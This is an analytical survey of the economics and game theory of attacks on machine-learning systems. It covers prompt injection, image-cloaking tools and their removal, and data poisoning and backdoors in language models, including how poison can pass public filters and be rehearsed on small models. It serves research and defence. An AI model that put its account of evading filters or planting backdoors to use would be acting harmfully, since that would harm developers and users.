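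A defender who acts last can still be predictable, so the attacker might know the defence in advance. In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) assume that the attacker adds poisoned examples before the defender filters the data and trains a model, but already knows the filtering method. One of their filters discarded examples too far from the average for their category. When the filter used the true averages, which no real defender would know, they could guarantee an error rate of at most about 7% in telling handwritten 1s from 7s, even with poison equal to 30% of the clean data. When it estimated the averages from the poisoned data, an attacker could shift them and push the error rate to 40%.

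A defender who moves second only has to find the attack that has happened, rather than prepare for every possible one. If the defender can't find it, moving second helps very little. Suppose there are 1,000 possible attacks, each stopped by a different defence, and the defender can choose only one defence. A defender who sees the attack stops it every time, while one who moves second but has to guess stops it one time in 1,000.

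In some systems, the defender can't detect the attack even with the finished input in hand. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) constructed language models that accept a harmful request hidden in a time-lock puzzle, a message that is quick to lock but takes a long computation to open. The model does the computation and follows the request. A filter that runs much faster than the model can't distinguish the prompt from an innocent one, if such puzzles are as hard to open as cryptographers believe. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that these models are contrived. Their main theorem also doesn't cover defenders who can examine the model's internals or run a check as slow as the model itself, and a developer looking for poison can do both.

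When attacks do leave recognisable traces, moving second can let the defender put the burden of avoiding every mistake on the attacker. Gaynor, in *The worst truism in information security*, objects to the saying that attackers need only one vulnerability while defenders must be perfect. A defender who monitors a system well forces intruders to be perfect, because one mistake may reveal them. A poisoner whose pages must pass several filters and a later audit could be in a similar position.

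Defenders would lack a specification whoever moved first. A developer who inspects the training data still needs some way to decide what counts as poison. Forty web pages that recommend the same hiking boot may be the work of one attacker or the honest opinions of forty walkers, and the developer may not be able to tell which from the text alone.

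## The economics of attack and defence

An attacker can get past a good defence by moving second. But many systems have poor defences even though better ones exist, partly because the people who could prevent an attack often lose little when it succeeds.

Anderson made this argument in 2001, using cash-machine fraud as an example. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks there became careless, and epidemics of fraud followed. American banks spent less on security but had much less fraud, because they spent the money more effectively.

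People also spend too little on security when the harm falls on strangers. Anderson cites the economist Hal Varian, who observed that a computer owner might pay $100 for software that protects their own machine, but hardly $1 for software that stops attackers from using that machine against Amazon. Varian proposed charging the networks that the hostile traffic came from, since they could pressure their customers.

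### Who bears the loss

The losses from attacks on language models often fall on someone other than the party best placed to prevent them. If an instruction hidden in an email makes a company's assistant forward the company's contracts to a stranger, the company bears the loss, even though the model's developer was probably best placed to prevent it. The developer still has some reason to care because it may lose customers, and Anthropic, for example, has paid for extensive outside testing.

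But developers also have reasons to hurry. Anderson points out that when an early lead tends to grow, it is rational for a company to ship an insecure product and fix it by version three. Companies that want outside programmers to build on their product also avoid security measures that get in those programmers' way. An agent that asked permission before sending each email would be safer, but fewer people would want to build on it.

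A firm that sells crawled text has less at stake than a developer. If its data contains a poisoned page, the harm will appear in someone else's model, perhaps a year after the sale, and may be impossible to trace back. The owner of a forum could often remove the page most easily, since they know what their regular contributors write about. But they would be spending their own time to protect a company they have no dealings with and may not want to help. SecurityWeek reports that when Google searched public websites for prompt injections, it found some meant to deter AI agents.

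Users bear much of the loss from an attack and can't inspect the training data or the model. A business can limit what its assistant is allowed to do, but that makes the assistant less useful.

### Security that buyers can't check

Customers could reward developers for better security if they could recognise it. Anderson illustrates this problem with a standard example from economics. A town has 100 good used cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000 each, and only the sellers know which are which. Buyers will pay the average, $2,000. At that price nobody sells a good car, so buyers learn to expect a bad one, and the price falls to $1,000.

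A company choosing a prompt-injection filter is in a similar position. Two filters might each stop 99% of a fixed list of attacks, while only one also stops most adaptive attacks. If the better filter cost five times as much to develop, its maker would struggle to recover the money from customers who see identical scores. Anderson adds that managers often knowingly buy inferior products from big-name suppliers because they are unlikely to be fired for it.

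Independent testing could help, but it matters who pays for it. Under an older American scheme, the government evaluated the products it was going to rely on. Under a later international scheme, the Common Criteria, vendors paid commercial laboratories to do the evaluations, which gave vendors a reason to look for the most lenient one. Anderson had been involved in about half a dozen disputes over these evaluations and didn't find the scheme satisfactory in any of them. AISI's tests of language models are closer to the older scheme, since a government body runs them.

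### Incentives in research

Researchers who publish a defence usually test it themselves. If they spend another month looking for a better attack and find one, they may have no paper to publish, so even entirely honest researchers have a reason to stop early. Tramèr and colleagues broke defences that had already passed adaptive tests by the researchers who proposed them.

Breaking a defence also usually takes less work than building one. A defence has to survive whatever other people try, while breaking it takes only one attack that works, often adapted from an old one. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese et al., 2022) reviewed the 88 papers on machine-learning security that appeared at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, and found that 72% focused on attacks and 28% on defences. That doesn't prove that attacks take less work, since reviewers may simply find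 them more interesting.

Attack papers provide some of the independent testing that buyers lack, but they give little information about which defences are worth paying for. Only 20% of the 88 papers included experiments on real systems, and 27% did not mention economics.

### What robustness costs

A company that could recognise a better defence might still reasonably decline it. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, work out when a more robust but less accurate model is worth having. In their simplest case, an error costs the same whether or not an attacker caused it. The ordinary model fails against every attack, while the robust one handles attacks as well as it handles everything else. The robust model is then worth having if

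z < A × p

where A is the ordinary model's accuracy, p is the share of inputs that are attacks, and z is the accuracy that the company gives up. If the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, the robust one must be at least 94.05% accurate. If only one input in 10,000 is an attack, the company can afford to lose less than a hundredth of a percentage point.

The answer changes a lot if attacks cost more than ordinary errors. If 1% of inputs are attacks and each successful one costs ten times as much as an ordinary mistake, the company could, by the same reasoning, give up about 8.7 points of accuracy. However, this calculation overstates the benefit of robust networks, which in practice still misclassify many attacked images.

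Raff and colleagues also say that training a robust model can easily take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary training. They don't explain how they reached this figure, which is far higher than the increase of about eight times for seven-step adversarial training.

Layers around a language model avoid most of that training cost but add to the cost of every conversation. For a service that spends $100 million a year on computing, Anthropic's original classifiers would have added $23 million. Refusals also cost money, since a customer whose legitimate chemistry question is blocked may not come back. Anthropic's later version reduced both costs.

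Gavish (2026) writes in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that a company can't solve prompt injection and move on. A security budget therefore has to cover defences against new attacks every year.

### The attacker's break-even point

Attackers have costs too. An attack is worth repeating if

G > c × N

where G is the gain from one success, c is the cost of one attempt, and N is the average number of attempts needed for a success. An attack that works 1% of the time has an N of 100. The attacker also has to recover the one-off cost of developing the attack.

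Spam is one of the few attacks for which there are good figures. In 2008, researchers infiltrated Storm, a network of hijacked computers that sent spam, and changed the links in some of its messages so that they led to the researchers' own copies of the advertised websites. Over 26 days, almost 350 million of these messages advertised a pharmacy. Mail servers accepted about a quarter of them, and spam filters then removed many of those. The messages produced 10,522 visits to the site and 28 attempted purchases, averaging just under $100.

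That is about 0.08 sales per million messages, so N was about 12.4 million. The going rate for sending spam was about $80 per million messages, which gives

c × N = $80 × 12.4 ≈ $990

for each sale worth about $98. The pharmacy would probably have kept half of that, leaving the spammer with $49. To break even, a spammer would have needed to send messages for less than $4 per million.

Storm kept sending pharmacy spam even though its success rate was too low for someone renting the network to make money. The researchers suspected that Storm's owners were running the campaign themselves, which would have made their main cost roughly that of two or three good programmers. The researchers estimated that the whole network could bring in about $3.5 million a year before the pharmacy took its share, so the owners probably made a profit.

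An attack success rate is therefore of little use for judging whether a defence will deter anyone unless the attacker's costs are also known. If a defence lets through 1% of prompt injections, the attacker's success rate is about 120,000 times the rate at which Storm's targets tried to buy something. Suppose one in 10,000 shopping agents that read a malicious web page sends the attacker $50. The attack is profitable if getting each agent to read the page costs less than half a cent. Serving the page to one more reader costs almost nothing.

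Defenders can make each attempt harder as well as increase the number needed. Apruzzese and colleagues describe how Facebook checks for automated behaviour, fake accounts and unusual activity before it uses a classifier to judge a post's content. Blocked spammers usually can't tell which layer caught them, so they don't know what to change. Someone who loses an account after a few failed jailbreaks has a similar problem.

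The number of attempts can be a poor guide to an attacker's costs, because expertise is expensive. In a 2021 contest to disguise ten phishing pages so that seven detectors would miss them, the winning pair needed 320 queries and took 42 days, while a contestant working alone needed 608 queries and took 12 days. The winners waited to see how their rivals did, which exaggerates the difference in time. Even so, a criminal would probably rather send 288 more queries than spend another month.

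### What real attackers do

If attackers think this way, they should use the cheapest method that works, and Apruzzese and colleagues found that they mostly do. In August 2022, the AI Incident Database held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures, but a search for "evasion" returned only two and a search for "adversarial machine learning" only six.

Apruzzese and colleagues also examined pages that a commercial phishing detector had found hard to classify in July 2022. Two of the researchers looked through 4,600 of these and stopped once they had found 100 that might be deliberate evasion. The phishers had changed the style of the company's name in 25 of them, blurred the logo in 23 and cropped images in 20. None of this requires calculating a gradient, although the researchers acknowledge that they can't prove how anyone made the pages.

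The sample also included only pages that the detector was uncertain about, so it would have excluded any attack good enough to make the detector confident that a page was harmless. But there is little reason to think such attacks were common, since blurring a logo often worked.

Raff and colleagues conclude that attacks designed with machine learning are unlikely in most business settings. They reviewed eight supposedly real-world cases and found that most had happened only in laboratories, made little sense for a real attacker, or had simpler remedies. In the costliest case, thieves used stolen photographs and deepfakes to pass a face-recognition check at a Chinese government tax office and obtained $77 million. Raff and colleagues argue that requiring fingerprints or in-person registration would have been a better safeguard than making the model more robust.

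This is good evidence that an ordinary company should secure its passwords before it defends against gradient-based attacks. The evidence applies less well to developers of large language models. Raff and colleagues make exceptions for governments, banks and companies whose models other businesses build on, and the leading AI developers belong to the last group. They also consider attacks impractical if they need full access to a model, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model has that access.

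Language models have also made crude attacks more capable. Making an adversarial image required some mathematics, but a person can write a jailbreak or a prompt injection in plain English, and others can copy it for free. Entrants in Nasr and colleagues' contest only had to type prompts. Jain and colleagues used language models as attackers, so the skilled labour that made sophisticated attacks expensive may also be getting cheaper.

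The incidents recorded in 2025 and 2026 were still mostly crude attempts. In April 2026 Google reported that most of the prompt injections it found in Common Crawl were pranks or experiments by individual website owners, and that it saw few of the advanced techniques described in recent research. Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports similar findings from Forcepoint, a security company. Neither company found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, but Forcepoint saw the same injection templates on several domains, which suggested organised tooling.

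Google's search began with known injection patterns, so it was bound to miss attackers who had invented new ones. Common Crawl also leaves out the major social media sites and private email. The data supports the claim that most visible attackers are unsophisticated, but not the stronger claim that serious attacks will remain improbable. As Forcepoint points out, hijacking an assistant that can only summarise pages does little harm, but an agent that can make payments is a valuable target. In the break-even condition, G is rising while c stays close to zero.

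### What the economics predicts for poisoning

Poisoning is much less attractive than prompt injection as a way to make money quickly. An injection can pay off the day an agent reads it, whereas a poisoner has to wait for a crawl, a training run and a release, and the attack can fail at every stage. Suppose the chance that a developer collects the pages is one in two, and three further steps each have a one-in-five chance: enough pages pass the filters, the behaviour survives post-training, and the attacker finds a profitable use for it. The overall chance is then 1 in 250, so a campaign that costs $10,000 needs a payoff of more than $2.5 million to profit on average, even ignoring the delay. These numbers are illustrative, and placing the data could cost far less. Several developers may also collect the same pages, which gives the poisoner more chances at no extra cost.

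A backdoor also requires the attacker to get the trigger into the model's input, and someone who can do that can often try a prompt injection instead. Ordinary criminals should therefore mostly prefer prompt injection while it works so well. Poisoning is more likely to come from patient attackers with a lot to gain, such as a government that wants to influence what models say about a war, or a spy agency that wants a weakness in widely used code. Companies that want favourable answers about their products also have a motive, and they may poison training data without intending to.

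Raff and colleagues rate poisoning as unrealistic when the attacker lacks full access, and they found no real cases of such attacks. The rating is their own judgement, made with ordinary companies in mind, which can check who labels their data. Among other remedies, they suggest attaching a digital signature to each item of data and its label so that later tampering can be detected. This costs little, but it doesn't protect against a page that was already poisoned when its author published it.

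Finding poisoned pages is expensive, and the benefit is spread widely. In the earlier example, a detector with a 1% error rate flagged about 970 million innocent pages. If a language model could review each for one cent, the bill would be about $9.7 million. A developer that paid for this and published the results would also clean its rivals' data. If it kept the results secret, its rivals would have to pay for the same work again. Common Crawl gives its archive away, so it couldn't recover the cost through sales.

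Developers have more reason to check their data than site owners or suppliers, since poison damages their own product and retraining a large model is expensive. But a manager who asks for $9.7 million to look for poison will struggle to name a company it has harmed. Filters that also improve the model are much easier to justify, so developers will probably pay for those first, whether or not the filters catch a careful poisoner.

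## The case that poisoning favours the defender

Souly and colleagues found that a few hundred documents can plant a backdoor in a model, whatever its size. Anthropic, which ran the study with AISI and the Alan Turing Institute, explained in October 2025 why it had published a result that seems to help attackers. It called poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker chooses the poisoned documents before the defender inspects the dataset and the trained model. On this view, publishing the result mostly helps defenders, because they can still act on it.

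Anthropic also argued that attackers already struggled to get their pages into a training set, so knowing how many they need helps them only a little. An attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could make that page longer. Anthropic added that the poison has to survive post-training and any defence aimed at it, but acknowledged that publishing might still encourage people to try.

*Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) had given a much fuller version of the argument four years earlier. It claimed that the order of moves makes poisoning photographs hopeless for people who want to hide their faces.

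### The static and dynamic games

Some companies copy labelled photographs from social media so that their customers can identify strangers. Fawkes and LowKey are public tools that make barely visible changes to a person's photographs before she posts them. A face-recognition model trained on the altered photographs should then fail to recognise her in a new, unaltered one, such as a still from a security camera. Because she is tampering with training data, she is the attacker, and the company collecting her photographs is the defender.

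The usual way to judge such a tool is what Radiya-Dixit and colleagues call a static game. The attacker has photographs X of the people named in Y, and publishes altered versions X′. The defender trains a model f on X′ and Y. The attacker wins if

f(x) ≠ y

for a new, unaltered photograph x of person y, provided that X′ still looks like X to a human. Then the game ends.

"Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition" models the contest as a dynamic game with many rounds. The attacker is a person who alters her pictures to avoid being recognised, and the defender is a company that trains a facial recognition model on them. In each round the attacker posts new pictures, either side may change its method, and the company keeps everything from earlier rounds. Suppose that in round 8 the company finds a training method that resists every alteration used up to round 5. It can train on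 the pictures from the first five rounds and ignore the rest. Faces change slowly enough that pictures of someone at 20 can identify her at 30, so the company can now recognise her whatever she posts next.

A picture posted in round 5 therefore has to defeat the training methods used in that round and every later one for as long as her face stays recognisable, while the company needs only one method that works. In an evasion attack, the attacker needs only one success.

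The company can find that method in two ways. An adaptive trainer runs the public tool on photographs of other people and teaches the model to recognise the same person in the altered and original versions. This is much easier than adversarial training, because the alteration doesn't change as the network improves. An "oblivious" trainer, which doesn't know that the tool exists, waits for a better recognition model and applies it to the photographs it already has.

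### Fawkes and LowKey on trial

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested both approaches on FaceScrub, a collection of more than 50,000 photographs of 530 celebrities. They treated 70% of each person's photographs as posted online and the other 30% as new pictures to identify. In each run, one celebrity altered all of their posted photographs and the other 529 altered none. They averaged the results over 20 celebrities. The recognition model converted every photograph into a list of numbers and matched each new picture to the closest posted one.

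The tools worked against WebFace, an existing recognition model. Its error rate was 55–77% for people who used them, depending on the tool, and 8% for people who did not. The adaptive trainer then retrained WebFace on altered and original photographs of 265 other celebrities, after which the error rate was no higher for users of either tool than for anyone else.

The same access was enough to train a good detector. At the tools' strongest settings, the detector caught 99.8% of altered photographs, and 99.8% of those it flagged were altered. Having the exact tool helps, but a trainer doesn't always need it. A detector trained only on Fawkes also caught nearly all LowKey photographs, though one trained only on LowKey caught just 44% of Fawkes photographs.

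To test the case of the oblivious trainer, they tried the tools on recognition models that nobody had trained to resist them. The table shows which tools hid their users from some of these models, with the retrained WebFace for comparison.

| Recognition model | Fawkes, July 2020 | Fawkes, April 2021 update | LowKey, January 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebFace | Works | Works | Works |
| Celeb1M | Fails | Works | Works |
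| MagFace | Fails | Fails | Works |
| CLIP, adapted to faces | Fails | Fails | Mostly fails |
| WebFace, retrained on the tools' output | Fails | Fails | Fails |

The first version of Fawkes, which had 500,000 downloads by April 2021, hid people only from the model it was built against. The update produced a 100% error rate on its new target, Celeb1M, but still failed against MagFace. LowKey did better, raising the error rate from about 8% to 16% even against the adapted version of CLIP, a general image model from OpenAI, but that would leave a user identifiable in five photographs out of six.

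Radiya-Dixit and colleagues take this as evidence that a trainer can simply wait, since models that defeat each tool appeared within a year of its release. The dates support this only weakly. MagFace came out eight months after the first Fawkes, but that version already failed against older models. MagFace also came out a month before the updated Fawkes, which failed against it, and CLIP appeared in the same month as LowKey. The tests do show that the tools fail against models their makers hadn't prepared for.

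Another of their experiments is better evidence of how the effect of altered pictures changes over time. They altered ordinary pictures to fool four of the leading image-recognition networks of 2015, and the networks' accuracy fell from 93% to zero, counting a picture as correct if the right label was among a network's top five guesses. A network from December 2015 got 36% of the same altered pictures right. One from October 2020 got 86% right, compared with 97% for unaltered pictures, so most of the effect had disappeared within five years. The improvement between those dates was uneven, and the experiment altered inputs to finished networks, not training data. But Fawkes and LowKey also depend on this kind of alteration carrying over from one network to another.

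### Why they expect no arms race

A trainer can apply a better method to every picture already collected, while a toolmaker's better alteration protects only pictures that people have yet to post. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested a user who had altered half of her photographs with the old version of Fawkes and half with the update. The Celeb1M model's error rate was 6%, although the update alone defeated it completely, because the trainer could match her new pictures to the badly protected half. Most people have many unaltered photographs online, and even one greatly weakened the protection.

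This differs from the nine rounds of Go training, in which each side replaced its whole strategy every time, because a person who has posted a picture can't replace it.

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues also found that their most robust models were slightly less accurate on ordinary photographs, which might deter a company from adopting them if few people used the tools. They solved this by running MagFace first and turning to a robust model only when MagFace was unsure, which happened for fewer than 2% of ordinary photographs. The combination was at least as accurate as MagFace alone.

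In *FoggySight*, Evtimov, Sturmfels and Kohno (2020) proposed crowding out the millions of clean photographs that companies already had. Other users would post decoys, pictures of themselves altered so that a model mistakes them for the person seeking privacy. A search for her would then return strangers. If the decoy-makers had access to the recognition model, two to four decoys per clean photograph were enough. Without that access they needed more decoys and stronger alterations, but under the right settings they cut identification by Microsoft's Azure Face service to below 10%.

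Radiya-Dixit and colleagues reply that a company can avoid every decoy by using only photographs posted before the first of these tools came out. That seems decisive for anyone whose face was online by then. It doesn't work on a teenager who has just opened an account, so to recognise her the company would have to wait or adapt. They add that a tool that altered each user's pictures in a different, secret way might defeat a company that adapts, but nobody had built one, and a company could still defeat it by waiting. They conclude that people need laws against this use of face recognition, and that the tools may do harm by persuading cautious people to post photographs they would otherwise have kept private.

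### The same contest over art

The University of Chicago laboratory that built Fawkes later built tools for artists. According to Chicago Magazine's *The Great AI Art Heist*, Ben Zhao, one of its researchers, offered help at a public discussion of AI art. The painter Karla Ortiz said she would love a tool that made image generators produce bananas whenever someone typed in her name.

Glaze, released in March 2023, alters a digital artwork so that an image generator has trouble learning its style. Nightshade, which followed, alters a picture so that a generator learns to draw the wrong thing. For example, a picture might look like a teapot to a person but like a bicycle to the generator. A generator trained on enough of these pictures, all captioned "teapot", starts to draw bicycles when asked for teapots. The two tools have been downloaded more than 8.8 million times, according to the project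 page for LightShed, a later method for defeating them.

*Glaze* (2023), which introduced the tool of that name, concedes that a generator can still copy an artist's style from work collected before the tool existed, and that any such tool is hard to make "future-proof".

Methods for removing the alterations arrived within months. One, called IMPRESS, looks for a picture that resembles the protected one but can be reproduced consistently by an image generator. Its creators shared their code with the Glaze team before publication, and the team responded with *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS* (2023). Other methods add noise to a picture and then use a generative model to clean it. *GLEAN* (2024), a paper on another removal method, reports that the Glaze team responded to these with public statements and version 2.1, which the team said was more resistant. An update can protect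 the pictures an artist releases afterwards, but a company that copied her earlier ones still has the versions with weaker protection.

The Glaze team has kept its code closed, which should hinder an adaptive trainer. *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024) reports that the team refused to share a version with adjustable settings. The testers used the public app at its highest setting and still found the protection unreliable.

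Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues also needed only the public tools for *LightShed* (2025). They ran the tools on ordinary pictures and trained a network on the results to recognise the pattern that each tool adds. Given a protected picture, the network estimates the alteration and subtracts it. It identified 99.98% of Nightshade pictures without wrongly flagging any clean ones, and what it learned from some tools carried over to others. Combining tools doesn't seem to help, since *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) found that applying Nightshade and then Glaze made the alteration easier to detect.

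By 2026 a trainer could remove the protection from pictures without knowing anything about the tools that had added it. Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need*, gave protected pictures to ordinary image-editing models with prompts such as "Denoise this image". They tested this against six schemes, including Mist, a tool similar to Glaze, and it worked better than the specialised removal methods they compared it with, including LightShed. More capable models removed more of the protection. This matches almost exactly the oblivious trainer that Radiya-Dixit and colleagues imagined, because developers had built the editing models for other purposes.

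Pleimling and colleagues then tested whether toolmakers could adapt. For two of the schemes, they added their removal method to the process that generates the alterations, so that the new alterations would be designed to survive it. The editing models removed those too. They think alterations to the broad, smooth features of an image may be more durable, but a watermarking scheme that works this way lost its mark when they cropped the picture by 0.7%.

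The toolmakers argue that poisoning can help artists even if trainers eventually learn to detect it. *Nightshade* (2023) presents its tool as a way to make it expensive to ignore an artist's opt-out. A trainer has to check millions or billions of pictures, and if it detects the altered ones and throws them out, the artist's work stays out of the training data, as she asked. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues' definition would count that as a win for the trainer, even though the artist has lost nothing.

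That reply works well against detection but less well against removal, because a trainer who can clean a picture can keep it. The cost argument also weakens, but doesn't disappear, as general-purpose image models become cheaper. If a crawl contained a million Nightshade pictures, a detector that caught 99.98% would miss 200. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which fewer than 100 were enough to corrupt one prompt in a widely used generator. The 200 missed pictures would probably do nothing if they were spread over thousands of subjects, but they might corrupt a prompt for a cartoon character if they all showed that character.

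The researchers who defeated these tools mostly say they want better ones. Foerster told the University of Cambridge that artists need to know they are still at risk, and her co-author Ahmad-Reza Sadeghi spoke of a chance to "co-evolve defenses". Radiya-Dixit and colleagues' argument suggests that better tools would protect only future art. But artists keep producing new work, and they may care more about protecting it than people care about protecting new photographs of the same face.

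### Poisoning as protest

Some campaigners now publish data meant to poison language models. Poison Fountain, launched in January 2026, supplies links that website owners can hide in their pages to lead crawlers to an almost endless supply of faulty text and code. Its stated aim is "to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems" (quoted in Landymore, 2026, *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*). According to Red Hot Cyber, five people were involved, some of them employees of major AI companies. It also reports that they drew the idea largely from Anthropic's October study, so the risk Anthropic had acknowledged was real, at least in the sense that people tried.

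Zhang and colleagues measured how far the output of such tools gets into training data. They examined Poison Fountain and two "tarpits", programs that trap a crawler in an endless maze of generated pages. Common Crawl had stored 564 distinct documents from three addresses that people had disclosed on Reddit. One tarpit page had reached FineWeb, a public pretraining dataset.

The filters Zhang and colleagues reproduced did little to stop the faulty code. Two-thirds of Poison Fountain's samples contained invented facts, misused functions or broken logic, yet 93.6% passed a public filtering process for code, compared with 95.0% of real code. Only 16.4% of tarpit pages got through at first, but 91.9% did after the researchers added a full stop to the end of each paragraph.

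These figures show what can enter a dataset, not whether any model became worse. The 564 documents aren't directly comparable to the 250 that planted a backdoor in the October study, because those 250 all taught the same response to the same phrase. Poison Fountain's errors are scattered over many subjects, so they don't reinforce one another in the same way, and correct code elsewhere in the training data contradicts them.

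Poisoning is also a small part of the protest. Zhang and colleagues found 3,312 actions against AI in the Reddit communities they studied, and in those devoted to arguing about AI, only 4.6% involved data poisoning. Altering images was far more common. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) describes a Reddit group with 46,000 followers whose members got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to report that Donald Trump had died of rabies. This was more likely output manipulation than poisoning, because a search summary draws on pages retrieved at the time of the search, so it is weak evidence of what any model learned. Wilkowski (2026), in *AI poisoning*, agrees that manipulating these systems is fairly easy but doubts that it counts as resistance to the exploitation of creative work.

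### What the argument depends on

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues' case is convincing for faces. It transfers to language models only if several facts about faces also hold for text.

This argument requires that the poisoner cannot change the poison once the defender has it. That is mostly true of web data, because Common Crawl keeps its copy of a page after the owner rewrites it. The exception is a dataset distributed as a list of web addresses, since an attacker can buy a listed domain after the list is compiled and then choose what the page contains. Even then, the developer who downloads the page can inspect it.

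The trainer must also be able to wait or do without new data. A face-recognition company can use photographs from before 2020 and lose very little. A language model trained only on pages from before 2020 would lack information about recent events and would write code for obsolete software, so its developers can drop a suspicious site but not all recent pages.

Waiting also helps the defender less when the attacker needs to succeed only briefly. A woman hiding from face recognition fails if any later model identifies her, but someone who wants to steal data through a backdoor may need it to work in only one model, for the few months that companies use that model. A better model the next year would not undo the theft.

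Poisoners get more feedback with text than with photographs, though they are supposed to get none. Common Crawl is public, so they can look up whether it stored their pages. Several filtering processes are public too, and anyone could discover the trick with the full stops by running one themselves. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda (2026)* models how planted text survives each stage from extraction to the final dataset. But poisoners can't see a developer's private filters, and they have to wait for a model's release to learn whether the attack worked. They get far less feedback than someone attacking a finished model, who gets hundreds of tries.

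Radiya-Dixit and colleagues could take for granted that a face-recognition company can measure the damage poisoning does to its model, and the argument so far has left this out. The company runs clean photographs of people it can already name through the model and counts the mistakes. If one model gets 70% of them wrong and another gets 8% wrong, the company chooses the second, without needing to know that Fawkes exists or that poison caused the difference.

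The same goes for any poison that makes a model generally worse. *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (Fowl, Chiang and colleagues, 2021) altered every training picture in CIFAR-10, and the accuracy of networks trained on the result fell from about 95% to 6%, below the 10% expected from random guessing. In the static game, that is about as strong as an attack can be. But anyone who tested such a network on a few dozen clean pictures would immediately see that something was wrong, and could look for other data or another way to train. Similarly, if Poison Fountain ever made a model bad at programming, the developer's ordinary programming tests would show it.

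A backdoor is designed to leave a model's ordinary behaviour unchanged. Anthropic counted its attack as successful only if the model produced gibberish after the trigger and behaved normally otherwise. A model that rhymes only after the phrase "marzipan lighthouse" would score as well on ordinary questions as a clean one, so the developer would have no reason to prefer the clean one. In facial recognition, a developer can wait until a better score on clean photographs shows that the poison has stopped working. Waiting would not help in the same way against a backdoor, because no ordinary score improves when the backdoor disappears. The larger models in the October study were also no harder to backdoor than the smaller ones.

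A trainer can adapt to Fawkes, Glaze and Poison Fountain because all three have to be public to attract users. The trainer can collect as many examples as it likes and learn what they have in common. A government planting a backdoor has no users to attract and would presumably never publish its method.

Anthropic's version of the argument relies on inspection rather than on waiting or a public tool. It also relies on the defender knowing that there may be something to find, which is why Anthropic thought publicity would help. "Somewhat" is a reasonable word for this advantage, because the developer holds both the data and the finished model and has months to examine them, but must work out what to look for with no drop in accuracy to alert it.

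## The case that poisoning favours the attacker

The poisoner commits first, but this may not help the defender much. Moving second helps only to the extent that the defender learns from the first move, and a developer who knows neither the attacker's target nor the trigger may learn nothing. The poisoner can also practise on public copies of the developer's tools and try again with each new model. If a backdoor is found after release, the developer may have to retrain the model to remove it.

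### Rehearsal on public pipelines

Many developers publish the software that turns web pages into training data, and Ettinger and colleagues also released their data and training recipes. A poisoner can run public filters on a draft page and revise it until it passes. They can then train a small model on a mixture of poisoned and ordinary pages to see whether it learns the intended behaviour. Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents needed barely changes with a model's size, so this cheap test should give a fair idea of how many a much larger model would need.

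Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, model poisoning as a game in which either the attacker or the defender moves first and the other responds. They consider both orders realistic, depending on whether the defender is aware of the threat. A developer who follows a published recipe has, in effect, moved first.

Poisoning can fail if the attacker doesn't know how the target network will be trained. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Vulnerabilities of Adversarial Learning Algorithm through Poisoning Attacks*, report that poison designed for ordinary training had no effect on networks that used adversarial training. They then trained their own network adversarially on the same data and used it to design new poison, which worked. They didn't need to know the structure or starting parameters of the network they were attacking.

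### Poison that passes the filters

The best precedent for this view comes from simple classifiers. Steinhardt and colleagues studied a defender who discards outliers and then trains a classifier that separates two categories with a flat boundary. They estimated the worst damage an attacker could do as

M = max over P of [min over θ of L(θ; C + P)]

Here C is the clean data, P is the poison (all of which must pass the filter), θ is the classifier's parameters, and L is its total error on C and P together, divided by the number of clean examples. The attacker chooses P, and then the defender trains on everything left after filtering.

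Swapping the max and the min gives a figure that is at least as large as M and much easier to calculate. For any fixed classifier, the most damaging poison is many copies of a single point, so a program can find that point, adjust the classifier slightly to fit it, and repeat. This gives an approximate upper bound on the damage, and the points it finds form a real attack. The bound holds only if the classifier does about as well on new data as on its training data, and if the filter removes little useful clean data.

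When the filter is fixed in advance, the attack does almost as much damage on large datasets as the upper bound allows. By this measure, the defender gains almost nothing from training after the attacker has chosen the poison, because it can't tell which of the points that pass the filter are poisoned and tries to fit them all.

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, then designed poisoned data to get past five common filters, each of which discarded the most suspicious 5% of training examples in each category. The table combines the two sets of results. For the later attacks, it gives the error under whichever filter worked best.

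| Study and filter | Task | Poison, as a share of clean data | Test error before | Test error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt and colleagues, filter given the true averages | Handwritten 1s and 7s | 30% | 1% | At most 4% |
| | Dogs and fish | 30% | 1% | At most 4% |
| | IMDB reviews, positive or negative | 3% | 12% | 23% |
| Steinhardt and colleagues, averages estimated from poisoned data | Handwritten 1s and 7s | 30% | 1% | 40% |
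| | Dogs and fish | 30% | 1% | 22% |
| Koh and colleagues, five filters | Enron emails, spam or not | 3% | 3% | 24% |
| | IMDB reviews, positive or negative | 3% | 12% | 29% |
| | Dogs and fish | 3% | 1% | 8% |
| | Handwritten 1s and 7s | 3% | 1% | Little change |

Text was much easier to poison than pictures of digits. The IMDB reviews contain 89,527 distinct words, most of which are unrelated to whether the reviewer liked the film. An attacker can combine these irrelevant words in many ways while staying close to the average review.

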